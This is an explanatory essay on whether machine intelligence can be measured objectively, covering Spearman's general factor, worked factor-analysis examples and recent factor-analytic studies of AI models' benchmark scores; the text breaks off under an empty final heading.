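# Measuring machine intelligence objectively: factor analysis, human tasks and search efficiency

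## What is being measured, and what would make the measure objective

Psychologists measure general intelligence by giving many mental tests to many people and working out what the scores have in common. In the last few years, researchers have begun to do the same with AI models, using benchmarks (standard sets of problems with known answers) in place of the tests. The problem is that people chose the tests to measure other people. A machine that does well on them may be intelligent in some broad sense, or it may just resemble humans in the respects that examiners choose to test. Computer scientists have proposed several replacements based on mathematics, but it is not obvious how many of the human choices these remove.

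Suppose one AI system, A, answers 90% of school and university exam questions correctly, and another, B, answers 60%. Suppose also that on a task no student would be set, predicting the next digit after seeing the first thousand digits output by a randomly chosen short computer program, B is right 95% of the time and A 20%. Their overall scores are averages over a battery, meaning the set of tests that every test-taker sits. If the battery has eight exams and two digit tasks, A scores 76 and B scores 67. If it has two exams and eight digit tasks, A scores 34 and B scores 88. Even when a computer marks every answer and the arithmetic is correct, which system ranks as more intelligent depends on who chose the tests.

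Giving the exams more weight because they reflect usefulness to humans, as many people will want to do, makes the score human-centred, meaning that it takes its tasks, its scale or its baseline from humans. That weighting may still suit someone who wants a system to do human work. Adding more tests does not obviously help. Much of AI research has moved to larger and wider sets of tasks to stop developers from specialising in one, but Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that it was still unclear whether the best-performing methods were also the most general.

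### Spearman's claim

People have wanted a measure of intelligence that does not depend on a particular schooling or culture since the beginning of the 1900s, according to Wolfram's *Defining intelligence*. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904) complained that earlier researchers had taken their list of mental faculties from introspection and then assumed that their tests measured them. He chose to assume nothing in advance about which mental activity deserves the name "intelligence". He would collect everything that might qualify, such as examination results, teachers' judgments of cleverness and common sense outside school, and examine how they correlated.

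His tool was the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when the people who score above the group's average on one test tend to score above average on another. If xᵢ and yᵢ are person i's scores on the two tests, and x̄ and ȳ are the group's averages, the usual formula is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Every term compares a person with the group's average, so a correlation always belongs to some group. That group is the reference population.

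Spearman tested the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire on how small a difference they could detect in pitch, brightness and weight. He compared the results with three rankings of the same children, one for cleverness in school and two, from different judges, for common sense outside it. All nine correlations were positive, between 0.25 and 0.47, averaging 0.38. He also correlated Classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, and all fifteen pairs were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83.

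Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single unobserved variable that accounts for most of what the tests in a battery share. Factor analysis is the statistical method that extracts g from the correlations. A test's loading is how strongly it relates to the factor.

Beyond finding positive correlations, Spearman wanted to know how the element common to the intelligence rankings related to the element common to the sensory tests. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero, so he corrected for it by dividing the average correlation between the two sets of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each set: 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25). He put the answer at 1.01. Two other calculations gave 1.04 and 0.96, and the average was 1.00. He got 1.00 again from 22 boys at the preparatory school. He concluded that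 the two common elements coincide, regardless of the procedure or even how alike the test-takers were. If true, this result should be "reproducible in all times, places, and manners".

Spearman's ranking of school subjects was objective in the sense that he derived it from correlations rather than deciding beforehand which subjects took more intelligence. The order surprised him. Classics (0.99 with general intelligence, after his corrections) and French ranked above English, and music was lower, at 0.70. But he could rank only the subjects the school taught, which included Latin and Greek because it prepared boys for Harrow.

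### A capacity, and a pattern of differences

People use "general intelligence" to mean two different things. One is a capacity to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Humans have far more of it than chimpanzees do. The other is g, which describes how members of a group differ from each other.

The two are easy to confuse, partly because psychologists have used g in more than one way. Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence*, notes that g means both the result of a factor analysis and a general ability that is supposed to explain people's test performance. In 1904 Spearman put off the question of what his factor was, but he came to regard it as more than a statistic. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought it tapped into "mental energy".

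Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, explain why it is a mistake to treat g as a mechanism in the head. They were answering the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who had argued that g evolved to deal with novel problems, such as a fire started by lightning near the camp. Their counter-example is birth weight, which may cause differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. A statistician with no scales could infer birth weight as a hidden variable behind these differences, just as psychologists infer g, but it would be absurd to conclude that the body contains a birth-weight mechanism. The heart, by contrast, is something every normal person has, and would still have if all hearts worked equally well. Borsboom and Dolan also quote the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, who wrote that one could in theory study intelligence in a single person,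 but that nobody could have discovered g that way.

A species could therefore have the capacity and no g at all. If its members were all equally able and scored the same on each test, every xᵢ in the formula above would equal x̄, the numerator and denominator would both be zero, and the correlation would be undefined. In practice, luck and attention would make the scores vary a little, but the variation on one test would be unrelated to the variation on the next, so the correlations would be around zero. A factor analyst would find no general factor, even if the species were capable of building telescopes.

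Spearman himself dealt with a mild version of this. Researchers at Columbia University had found hardly any relation between laboratory tests and students' standing in their courses, an average correlation of 0.06. He replied that university students are a selection of the most able and so more alike than schoolchildren, which reduces all their correlations. (He laid more of the blame on the testing, which crammed 22 tests into 45 minutes.)

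The opposite inference, from a factor to a shared mechanism, is no safer. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation by Peter Molenaar and two co-workers in which each person's scores moved over time according to that person's own structure. Some people had one factor and others had as many as four, but an ordinary factor analysis across the whole population needed only one factor. This happened because comparisons between people depend partly on each person's average level, which the structure of that person's ups and downs does not determine. In a later simulation, Molenaar compared each person's score on the population's factor with the scores from that person's own data. The correlations were low, and some were negative.

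A strong or weak g among AI models would describe how the present models differ, but would not show whether any of them contains a general problem-solver. Even an impressive ability has no effect on the calculation if every model has it to the same degree. People still confuse the two questions partly because different researchers study them. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) found that research on general mechanisms and research on individual differences were still separate fields.

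### Four checks

"Objective" is a slippery word, and a measure can earn it in one respect while failing in others. A practical way to pin it down is to change something that ought not to matter and see whether the score stays the same. There are four such things to change:

1. who does the scoring (the scorer check);
2. the set of tasks, within reason (the task check);
3. the other systems that take the tests (the population check);
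4. the way someone describes the tasks or the outcomes (the description check).

Most tests can pass the scorer check with some effort. In Spearman's preparatory school, one examination paper correlated with another in the same subject at 0.86 on average, and one whole examination with another at 0.95. The two judges' ratings of the village children's common sense correlated at only 0.64. Spearman added that such figures show how reliable the testing is, not whether the exams test the right kinds of intelligence. A benchmark with fixed answers marked by a computer does even better on the scorer check. But systems A and B were marked perfectly, and their ranking still reversed when the battery changed.

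The population check separates a plain percentage from g. B's 95% on the digit task is the same whoever else attempts it, but a system's position on g depends on the correlations in the group, so new test-takers can change it even if the system stays the same. Some researchers avoid this by leaving the population out. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) splits general intelligence into capability and generality, where generality concerns how a system's capability spreads over tasks of different difficulty. Neither needs a comparison group. Someone still has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty, however, and if those ratings come from how often humans fail, the measure again depends on a reference population.

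The description check matters because describing the same results differently can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system solves two puzzles in 1 minute and 9 minutes, and another takes 4 minutes over each. The averages are 5 minutes and 4 minutes, so the second system is faster. Measured in puzzles per hour, the first system works at 60 and about 6.7, an average of 33, and the second at 15 and 15, so the first is more than twice as fast. Spearman found a similar effect. His correlations were larger when he scored children by the smallest difference they could detect under good conditions than when he scored them by how few mistakes they made.

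Researchers sometimes run checks of this sort. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity in AI models, found one factor behind the scores of 83 models in six domains, accounting for 81.5% of the variance. The factor held up when it was extracted again within each type of scoring, without the storytelling domain (81.4%), and on 500 random draws of 60 models. This is better practice than most, but the test is still limited because every draw came from the same 83 models and the five remaining domains came from the same battery. Leaving out one part of a battery cannot show what result a battery designed by someone with different interests would have given.

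Numerical precision has little to do with any of the checks. Spearman reported a correlation of 1.00 with a probable error of about 0.02, which looks very precise. But his intermediate results included 1.01 and 1.04, which are impossible values for a true correlation. At the second school, the brightness and weight tests had gone wrong, so he substituted the boys' rank in music and left out the eleven boys who took no music lessons. The probable error does not account for the effect of those choices.

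A less precise statement can be safer because it holds under more conditions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that a single component captures 90% of the variance among 19 AI models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Each figure may be right for its own models, benchmarks and method, but only a vaguer figure, "well over half", holds for both studies. The same applies to rankings. Suppose we add a system C to the opening example, with 50% on the exams and 15% on the digits. A beats C on both tasks, so no mixture of the two can put C ahead. A's score of 76 against B's 67, however, holds only for one mixture. "A is better than C" gives no amount, and a third kind of task could still overturn it, but it is more objective than the exact pair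 of scores.

A rival approach uses no test battery and scores a system by how well it narrows a search, based on how small a part of the possible outcomes it steered into and how much effort that took. This score still depends on how the outcomes are described. Someone who wants to roll a six is aiming for one outcome in six if the outcomes are the faces of the die, but one in two if they are "six" and "not six".

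## How to extract a general factor from test scores

A modern factor analysis starts with the same kind of data Spearman collected, a table with one row for each test-taker and one column for each test. The analyst puts the columns on a common scale, correlates them, fits a model to the correlations, decides how many factors to keep, and estimates each test-taker's score on those factors. With four tests, most of these steps need only school algebra.

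### The model, with four tests

To standardise a score, the analyst subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 65 becomes 1.5. Standardising puts a vocabulary test out of 80 and a memory test out of 12 in the same units, but it removes the absolute level of the scores. If everyone had scored 20 marks higher, the standardised scores would be identical.

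With standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the average, over all test-takers, of one score times the other. The simplest model of these correlations has a single factor:

zᵢ = wᵢg + sᵢ

Here zᵢ is someone's standardised score on test i, g is that person's position on the factor, wᵢ is the test's loading, and sᵢ is the specific part, meaning everything peculiar to that test, including luck on the day. The model assumes that the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with each other. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, wᵢwⱼ.

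Suppose four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The analyst cannot see the loadings, only these correlations:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Test 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The tetrad difference is a simple check on whether one factor is enough. It is the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4, minus the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4. Under a one-factor model, each product equals all four loadings multiplied together, so the difference should be zero, apart from sampling error. Here both products are 0.3024 (0.72 × 0.42 and 0.63 × 0.48).

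The square of test 1's loading equals the product of its correlations with tests 2 and 3, divided by the correlation between tests 2 and 3, because their loadings cancel. This gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Using tests 3 and 4 instead gives 0.63 × 0.54 / 0.42, which is also 0.81.

Real data rarely fit a single factor exactly. If tests 3 and 4 were both arithmetic tests, they might correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The tetrad products would then be 0.43 and 0.30, and the last calculation would give a first loading of 0.75. Software therefore chooses the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations, and allows more factors when one fits badly.

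### How many factors, and who gets what score

Analysts usually choose the number of factors by looking at the table's eigenvalues. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the tests can have if the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance for a sum uncorrelated with that first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests. For the four tests, they are about 2.69, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.27.

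A common rule is to keep the factors with eigenvalues above 1, since a single standardised test already has a variance of 1. That leaves one factor here. But chance correlations can push an eigenvalue above 1, especially when there are few test-takers. With ten unrelated tests and twenty test-takers, the largest eigenvalue is typically above 2. Parallel analysis deals with this by generating many tables of random, unrelated scores, each the same size as the real table, and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables.

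Both methods still require some judgment. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi admits that when students ask how many factors they need, he can only offer rules of thumb based on inspecting a plot of the eigenvalues by eye.

The last step is to estimate each person's g. For the four tests, the best weights are about 0.55, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.11. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on tests 1 and 2, exactly average on test 3 and one standard deviation below average on test 4 has an estimated g of 0.55 + 0.26 − 0.11 = 0.70. The typical error of this estimate is 0.34, which is large given that g has a standard deviation of 1.

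Repeating the same tests would not remove all of this error. Shalizi points out that even perfectly reliable scores give only one equation per test, while the unknowns are g and a specific part for each test, which is one more than the number of equations. A person who does well on all four tests may have a high g and ordinary specific parts, or an ordinary g and four high specific parts. Adding different tests helps, because it makes it less likely that all the specific parts are high.

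### Why the first principal component is a bigger number

Many studies skip the model and report the first principal component. On the four tests it gives a noticeably different answer.

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that comes from the factor. For the four tests the squares are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.575, so the common factor explains 57.5% of the variance. The first principal component explains 67%, or 2.69 out of a total variance of 4.

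The difference arises because a component is a weighted sum of whole test scores, which include the specific parts. Of the component's variance of 2.69, about 2.29 comes from g and 0.40 from the specific parts of the four tests. Principal component analysis keeps the ones on the diagonal of the table, whereas factor analysis replaces each of them with the test's squared loading. The table then has only one eigenvalue above zero, 2.30, which is 57.5% of 4.

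The first principal component explains more variance than the common factor, and the gap is widest when the tests have little in common. Four unrelated tests have no common factor, but their first component still explains 25% of the variance. The gap also shrinks as tests are added. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, the common factor explains 30% of the variance however many tests there are, while the first component explains 47.5% with four tests and about 32% with forty. Principal component results from batteries of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. This matters for AI models because researchers often have only a handful of benchmarks.

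The individual scores change as well. The four tests' loadings on the component are 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73, which are much closer together than the true loadings of 0.9 to 0.6. The test-taker who got 0.70 on the factor gets only 0.38 on the component, because the bad result on test 4 now counts for nearly as much as the good one on test 1. In a discussion under dynomight (2021), *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, the statistician Radford Neal noted that the simple method is safe only if every measurement has the same amount of noise, and that there is no reason to expect different tests to meet this condition.

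### What human batteries give

In human test batteries, g is usually said to account for 40–60% of the variance, but estimates vary, partly because people divide by different totals. Shalizi, a critic, puts it between a quarter and two-thirds of all the variance in test scores, and typically around a third. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog post written to rebut him, gives 59% for a well-known battery, the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson, but that total includes only the variance the tests share through g or narrower factors, not the variance specific to each test.

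*Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) suggests "perhaps half" as a reasonable generalisation for the share of variance in test scores that g explains. The paper's loadings for 42 tests range from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. Squaring each loading gives g's share of the variance in that test, and these shares average 0.38, which is lower than the suggested half.

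For objectivity, the size of g matters less than whether different test batteries yield the same g. If the model is right, the choice of tests should hardly matter, because every test measures g to some degree and the specific parts average out over enough tests. Ten tests on any subjects, each with a g loading of only 0.6, give an estimate that correlates 0.92 with g, almost as good as the 0.94 from the four tests above. Spearman called this principle the "indifference of the indicator".

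Earlier researchers extracted the general factor, g, from one set of tests by several methods and found that the results correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson and colleagues explain that this proves very little. The statistician Samuel Wilks proved that any two weighted sums of positively correlated tests will correlate at close to 1 if all the weights are positive and there are enough tests.

Researchers compared the general factors (g) from three test batteries, which 436 adults took as part of a study of twins who had grown up apart. The batteries came from different developers. One stressed verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another stressed nonverbal reasoning and patterns, and the third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was more balanced. Within each battery, the researchers grouped the tests into three to five narrower factors and extracted g from those, so that a battery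 with many memory tests would not produce a g weighted towards memory. The three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

These correlations are impressive, although they are between the estimated factors, which are free of the error in any actual person's score. Later results are nearly as strong. *Still just 1 g* (2008) covers five batteries taken by 500 Dutch seamen. The batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Their general factors correlated at 0.95 or above, except in pairs that included the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar matrix puzzles, where the correlation fell as low as 0.77. Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), in *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, predicted correlations above 0.95 in five samples of children and found them in three, with 0.89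 and 0.92 in the other two.

The choice of indicators therefore has some effect on g. Floyd and colleagues quote Jensen's view that no method of factor analysis can yield exactly the same g from different tests. He called this problem psychometric sampling error, because a battery is a sample of possible tests and a narrow sample gives a poor estimate. The idea assumes a wider set of tests to sample from, which in all these studies was the tests that psychologists had thought worth giving to people. Whether g from different batteries would still agree if the tasks were not designed for humans has to be tested separately.

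### What the factor might be

Extracting a general factor does not settle why the tests correlate. Spearman noted in 1904 that correlations can arise in different ways. Two men's fortunes rise and fall together if both own shares in the same stock, while the weather was thought to correlate with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. He thought the distinction superficial, but psychologists have argued about it ever since.

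The simplest explanation is a single cause. Jensen suggested that g is the overall speed or efficiency of the brain, which all the specific abilities depend on. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* reproduces an analogy from his 1998 book: two electric motors share no parts but run off the same battery, so both slow down as it runs low. The cause need not be simple. A commenter under dynomight's post compares g to temperature, which has the same effects whether sunlight, friction or a chemical reaction raised it.

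The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that the same correlations could arise without a general cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent, equally important abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Test 1 uses 81, test 2 uses 64, test 3 uses 49 and test 4 uses 36. Tests 1 and 2 will share about 52 abilities (81% of 64, or 51.84). If each score is the sum of the abilities the test uses, the correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. For tests 1 and 2 this is 51.84 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72, and for tests 3 and 4 it is 17.64 / √(49 × 36) = 0.42. The other pairs also match the earlier table. The tetrad differences vanish and the loadings are again 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but each loading is now the square root of the fraction of the 100 abilities that the test uses.

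Tredoux (2025), in a commentary that sides with Spearman, replies that Thomson's model assumes general intelligence from the start. Every small ability can help with any test, so the pool is only a "reservoir of general intelligence sliced and diced into pieces". The objection has some merit, since a person's total across all 100 abilities in the model behaves just like g. But the two theories still have different implications. Improving one of Thomson's 100 abilities would help only the tests that use it, while in Spearman's theory a faster brain would help with everything.

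Jensen thought brain damage counted against Thomson, because some people lose one ability almost completely without losing others that normally correlate highly with it. If the two abilities shared many elements, the damage should have affected both. He also argued that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must share more elements than defining words and copying block patterns do, yet the digit tests correlate less. Finally, he asked why Raven's matrices, a puzzle test needing almost no knowledge, should have one of the highest loadings if loadings reflect how much of the mind a test uses. This objection is weaker now, because in Johnson and colleagues' data a modified version of Raven's loaded only 0.67, well below the three vocabulary tests at 0.81 or 0.82.

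A third theory, mutualism, which Han van der Maas and his colleagues published in 2006, holds that abilities start out unrelated but help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple model with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. Even if the two limits are unrelated across children, the finished abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55. In adults, the abilities would look as if they had a common cause even though they did not.

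Process overlap theory, proposed by Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. In this theory, each test requires several mental processes, and nearly all tests require some of the same ones, such as holding information in mind and controlling attention. These shared processes act as bottlenecks. A person who loses track of the question cannot make up for it with excellent spatial ability. The tests correlate because they share these bottlenecks, and g summarizes the correlations.

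Statisticians call a factor reflective if it causes the test scores and formative if it only summarises them (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026, *More than “just 1 g”?*). Jensen's g is reflective, but under mutualism g is formative, which van der Maas and his co-workers describe as "an index variable without a causal role". Sarraf and colleagues propose that there is one of each, a formative g associated mainly with knowledge tests and a reflective g associated mainly with reasoning. This idea is still speculative, and their genetic analysis suggests that the formative g can be distinguished from the reflective one but is weak.

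### Is a general factor inevitable?

Shalizi's criticism of g is mostly about what factor analysis can prove, and his central argument is algebraic. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a correlation table with only positive entries has a single largest eigenvalue, and the weights that go with it are all positive. So whenever all the tests in a battery correlate positively with each other (a "positive manifold"), every test loads positively on the leading factor. This is true whatever produced the correlations, so finding such a factor adds nothing to the finding that the tests correlate.

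The theorem doesn't specify how large the leading factor will be, so he ran simulations. He filled tables for five imaginary tests with random correlations between 0 and 1, discarding impossible combinations. Across a thousand tables, the leading factor described 47% of the variance on average, as much as in many real batteries. The average was still 40% when the correlations ranged from −1 to 1, but fell to 29% when they ranged from 0 to 0.5.

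Next he simulated a version of Thomson's theory, with 1,000 test-takers, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. One factor described 48% of the variance in his first run, but the average over a thousand runs was 29%. The first run also passed the standard statistical test for having only one factor, a test his first random table had failed by an enormous margin.

A large share of explained variance is therefore poor evidence for a single cause, and a good fit is not conclusive either. But the comparison gives only limited support to Thomson's theory. Shalizi says the theory's biggest problem is that the data it generates fit a one-factor model too well, since real intelligence tests, including Wechsler's, all fail the one-factor test. Spearman's original model fails for the same reason, so psychologists now add narrower factors below g.

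His other claim is about the tests themselves. Psychologists, he argues, accept a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones, so the positive manifold is something they built in. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* concedes the algebra but rejects this claim, with a list of batteries whose designers wanted nothing to do with g:

- The developers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson regarded g as a statistical artefact and set out to measure nine separate abilities. All the correlations among its 29 tests were positive, from 0.05 to 0.73.
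- The Cognitive Assessment System rests on a theory of four distinct mental processes. According to Floyd and colleagues, its general factor correlated at 0.98 with that of a later Woodcock-Johnson.
- The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget invented tasks to study how all children develop, with no interest in ranking them. In a battery of 27 such tasks, given to 150 children, every task loaded on one factor, at between 0.32 and 0.80. (The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which inflates correlations.)
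- In the study of separated twins, all 861 correlations among the 42 tests were positive, including those between tests from different batteries.

The reply is convincing on this point, because selection by test publishers cannot explain why batteries built on hostile theories agree. The reply also refutes Shalizi's remark that factors from different batteries will agree only by sheer luck, since Johnson and colleagues had found near-perfect agreement three years before he wrote.

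However, Thomson's theory can also explain that agreement, so the reply goes too far in treating it as evidence against him. If a second battery drew at random on the same 100 abilities as the four tests above, its tests would correlate with the original four by the same formula, and the two general factors would correlate at about 1. The general factors would differ only if the batteries drew on different sets of abilities.

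It also matters which tasks the batteries left out. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* dismisses the "bodily-kinesthetic intelligence" of dancers and athletes as a redefinition of the word. That may be reasonable, but it means someone decided what counted as a mental task before anyone calculated a correlation. Positive correlations also don't distinguish mental tasks from other tasks. In a study of physical fitness tests given to college students in Michigan, which dynomight reanalysed, most of the correlations among the men were positive and none were negative.

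### If the factor is only a summary

Even if the critics are right that g is an index of performance with no single cause behind it, it could still be useful because it predicts other results. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* cites a large British study in which g at age 11 accounted for about 59% of the differences in mathematics grades five years later, and 18% of the differences in art and design grades.

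The meaning of a disagreement between two batteries depends on whether g is a cause or a summary. If g is a cause, it has a true value that better tests would approach, so two batteries that disagree cannot both be right. If g is a summary, neither battery is wrong, just as two price indices can differ because only one includes rent. Adding a test to a battery then changes what the score measures, without bringing it closer to a true value.

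If g is a cause, raising it improves performance on every task that depends on it, including tasks outside the battery. If it is only a summary of the test scores, it rises whenever any one of them does, so someone who practises one kind of puzzle until it is easy will get a higher total without improving at anything else. A higher total is then only weak evidence of improvement on other tasks, which have to be tested separately.

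Defenders of g sometimes reply that height is a summary too, combining the lengths of many bones that different genes affect, and nobody calls it a myth. The comparison is partly fair, but intelligence tests have no equivalent of anatomy to determine which tasks belong in them. Anatomy determines which bones lie between the heel and the top of the head, so two people measuring the same child will include the same ones.

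## What factor analysis finds when the test-takers are AI models

Researchers who factor-analyse AI models use the same kind of table as psychologists, with a model in each row and a benchmark in each column. Most study language models, which learn to predict text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Scores on different benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, and the general factor is usually larger than the one in human test batteries. But AI models differ in ways that people don't. One model may be a thousand times larger than another, or three years newer, and either difference can raise every score.

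### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis that reviews this early work. Burnell and colleagues kept three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Comprehension was the largest and accounted for 33% of the variance the tasks shared. It correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so the three factors were far from independent.

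The comprehension factor also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of an AI model's parameter count, the usual measure of its size. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The three-factor statistical model fitted the data badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where psychologists normally want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had barely more test-takers than tests.

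Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between their twelve tests was 0.73.

A standard theory of human abilities separates fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. No version of it fitted the AI models' test scores acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, with an average loading of 0.81, and one other factor that mixed reading and writing with subject knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance.

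*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* asks in its subtitle whether this indicates general intelligence or achievement, and it chooses achievement. It argues that the factor resembles what psychologists call crystallised intelligence, meaning what someone has already learned, and it reports little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. That is a sensible reading, but Kearns notes that the test battery came mostly from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Such a battery will tend to produce a factor that looks like exam knowledge.

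### The factor in newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. In the human battery that Johnson and colleagues analysed, the lowest loading was 0.31, so the machine result is both stronger and more uniform.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed more recent models, using the 96 entries on a leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. An entry is one model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. The first principal component explained 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, because the first eigenvalue (9.53) was above its threshold of 1.79 and the second (0.91) was below its threshold of 1.57.

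Four of the twelve benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools over many steps. Using a test chosen in advance, Zhu found that these "economic" benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three factors, the four loaded together on one of them, but that factor correlated at 0.67 with another, and the loadings were very uncertain.

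*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the highest figure, 90%, but from a smaller dataset. The paper covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing, so the 90% was calculated from 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU, two on mathematics, one on programming and one on graduate-level science. The five benchmarks had almost identical weights on the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's score on this component is nearly the same as its average across the five.

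The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model, and that number predicts the individual scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index, the broadest battery among the studies in this section. The first component captured about half the variance, the lowest figure of these studies, and had positive weights on all the benchmarks listed. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI filled each gap using the models with the most similar results. This may have made the scores look more alike than they are, because it assumes that models that match on some benchmarks will match on the rest.

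A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This fits what people generally believe about Anthropic's priorities, so the second-largest pattern in the benchmark scores may reflect a company's strategy.

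### Why the number of factors varies

The studies agree on a strong general factor but not on how many others there are.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 2 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | about 0.75 | 1 |
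| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | about 0.88 | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 | 1 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the share of variance that the factor explains. Kearns and Zhu correlated ranks instead of raw scores.)

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for keeping factors. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The study used the looser rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, together with a target for the total variance explained.

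Sample size also affects how many factors are found, even with a stricter rule. Random scores for 4,395 models on 19 tasks have a largest eigenvalue of only about 1.1, so even a fairly weak factor can exceed it. With Zhu's 96 entries, the same factor might be indistinguishable from noise. Finding one factor in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that there is only one.

The choice of tests also limits which factors the analysis can find. Five broad benchmarks can't reveal five separate abilities, because identifying a factor requires several tests that share it. Kearns used 19 narrow tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Averaging such tasks into one benchmark score would hide most of the differences between them.

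Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) went further in *AI Cartography* by analyzing answers to individual questions. They compared six possible factor structures, using the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks. They preferred the structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. It predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone, scoring 0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A structure with six unrelated factors also scored 0.95 but fitted the correlations worse.

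The benchmark factors in this structure, which looks like a compromise between one factor and many, are not obviously abilities. When Hardy and colleagues also assigned the questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Some questions stayed correlated under every structure they tried. Models may share tendencies, such as how they process instructions, that affect their answers on several benchmarks and have little to do with what those benchmarks are meant to measure.

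The studies that agree on a strong general factor also share data sources, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* both used scores from the company Artificial Analysis.

### Newer models and larger models

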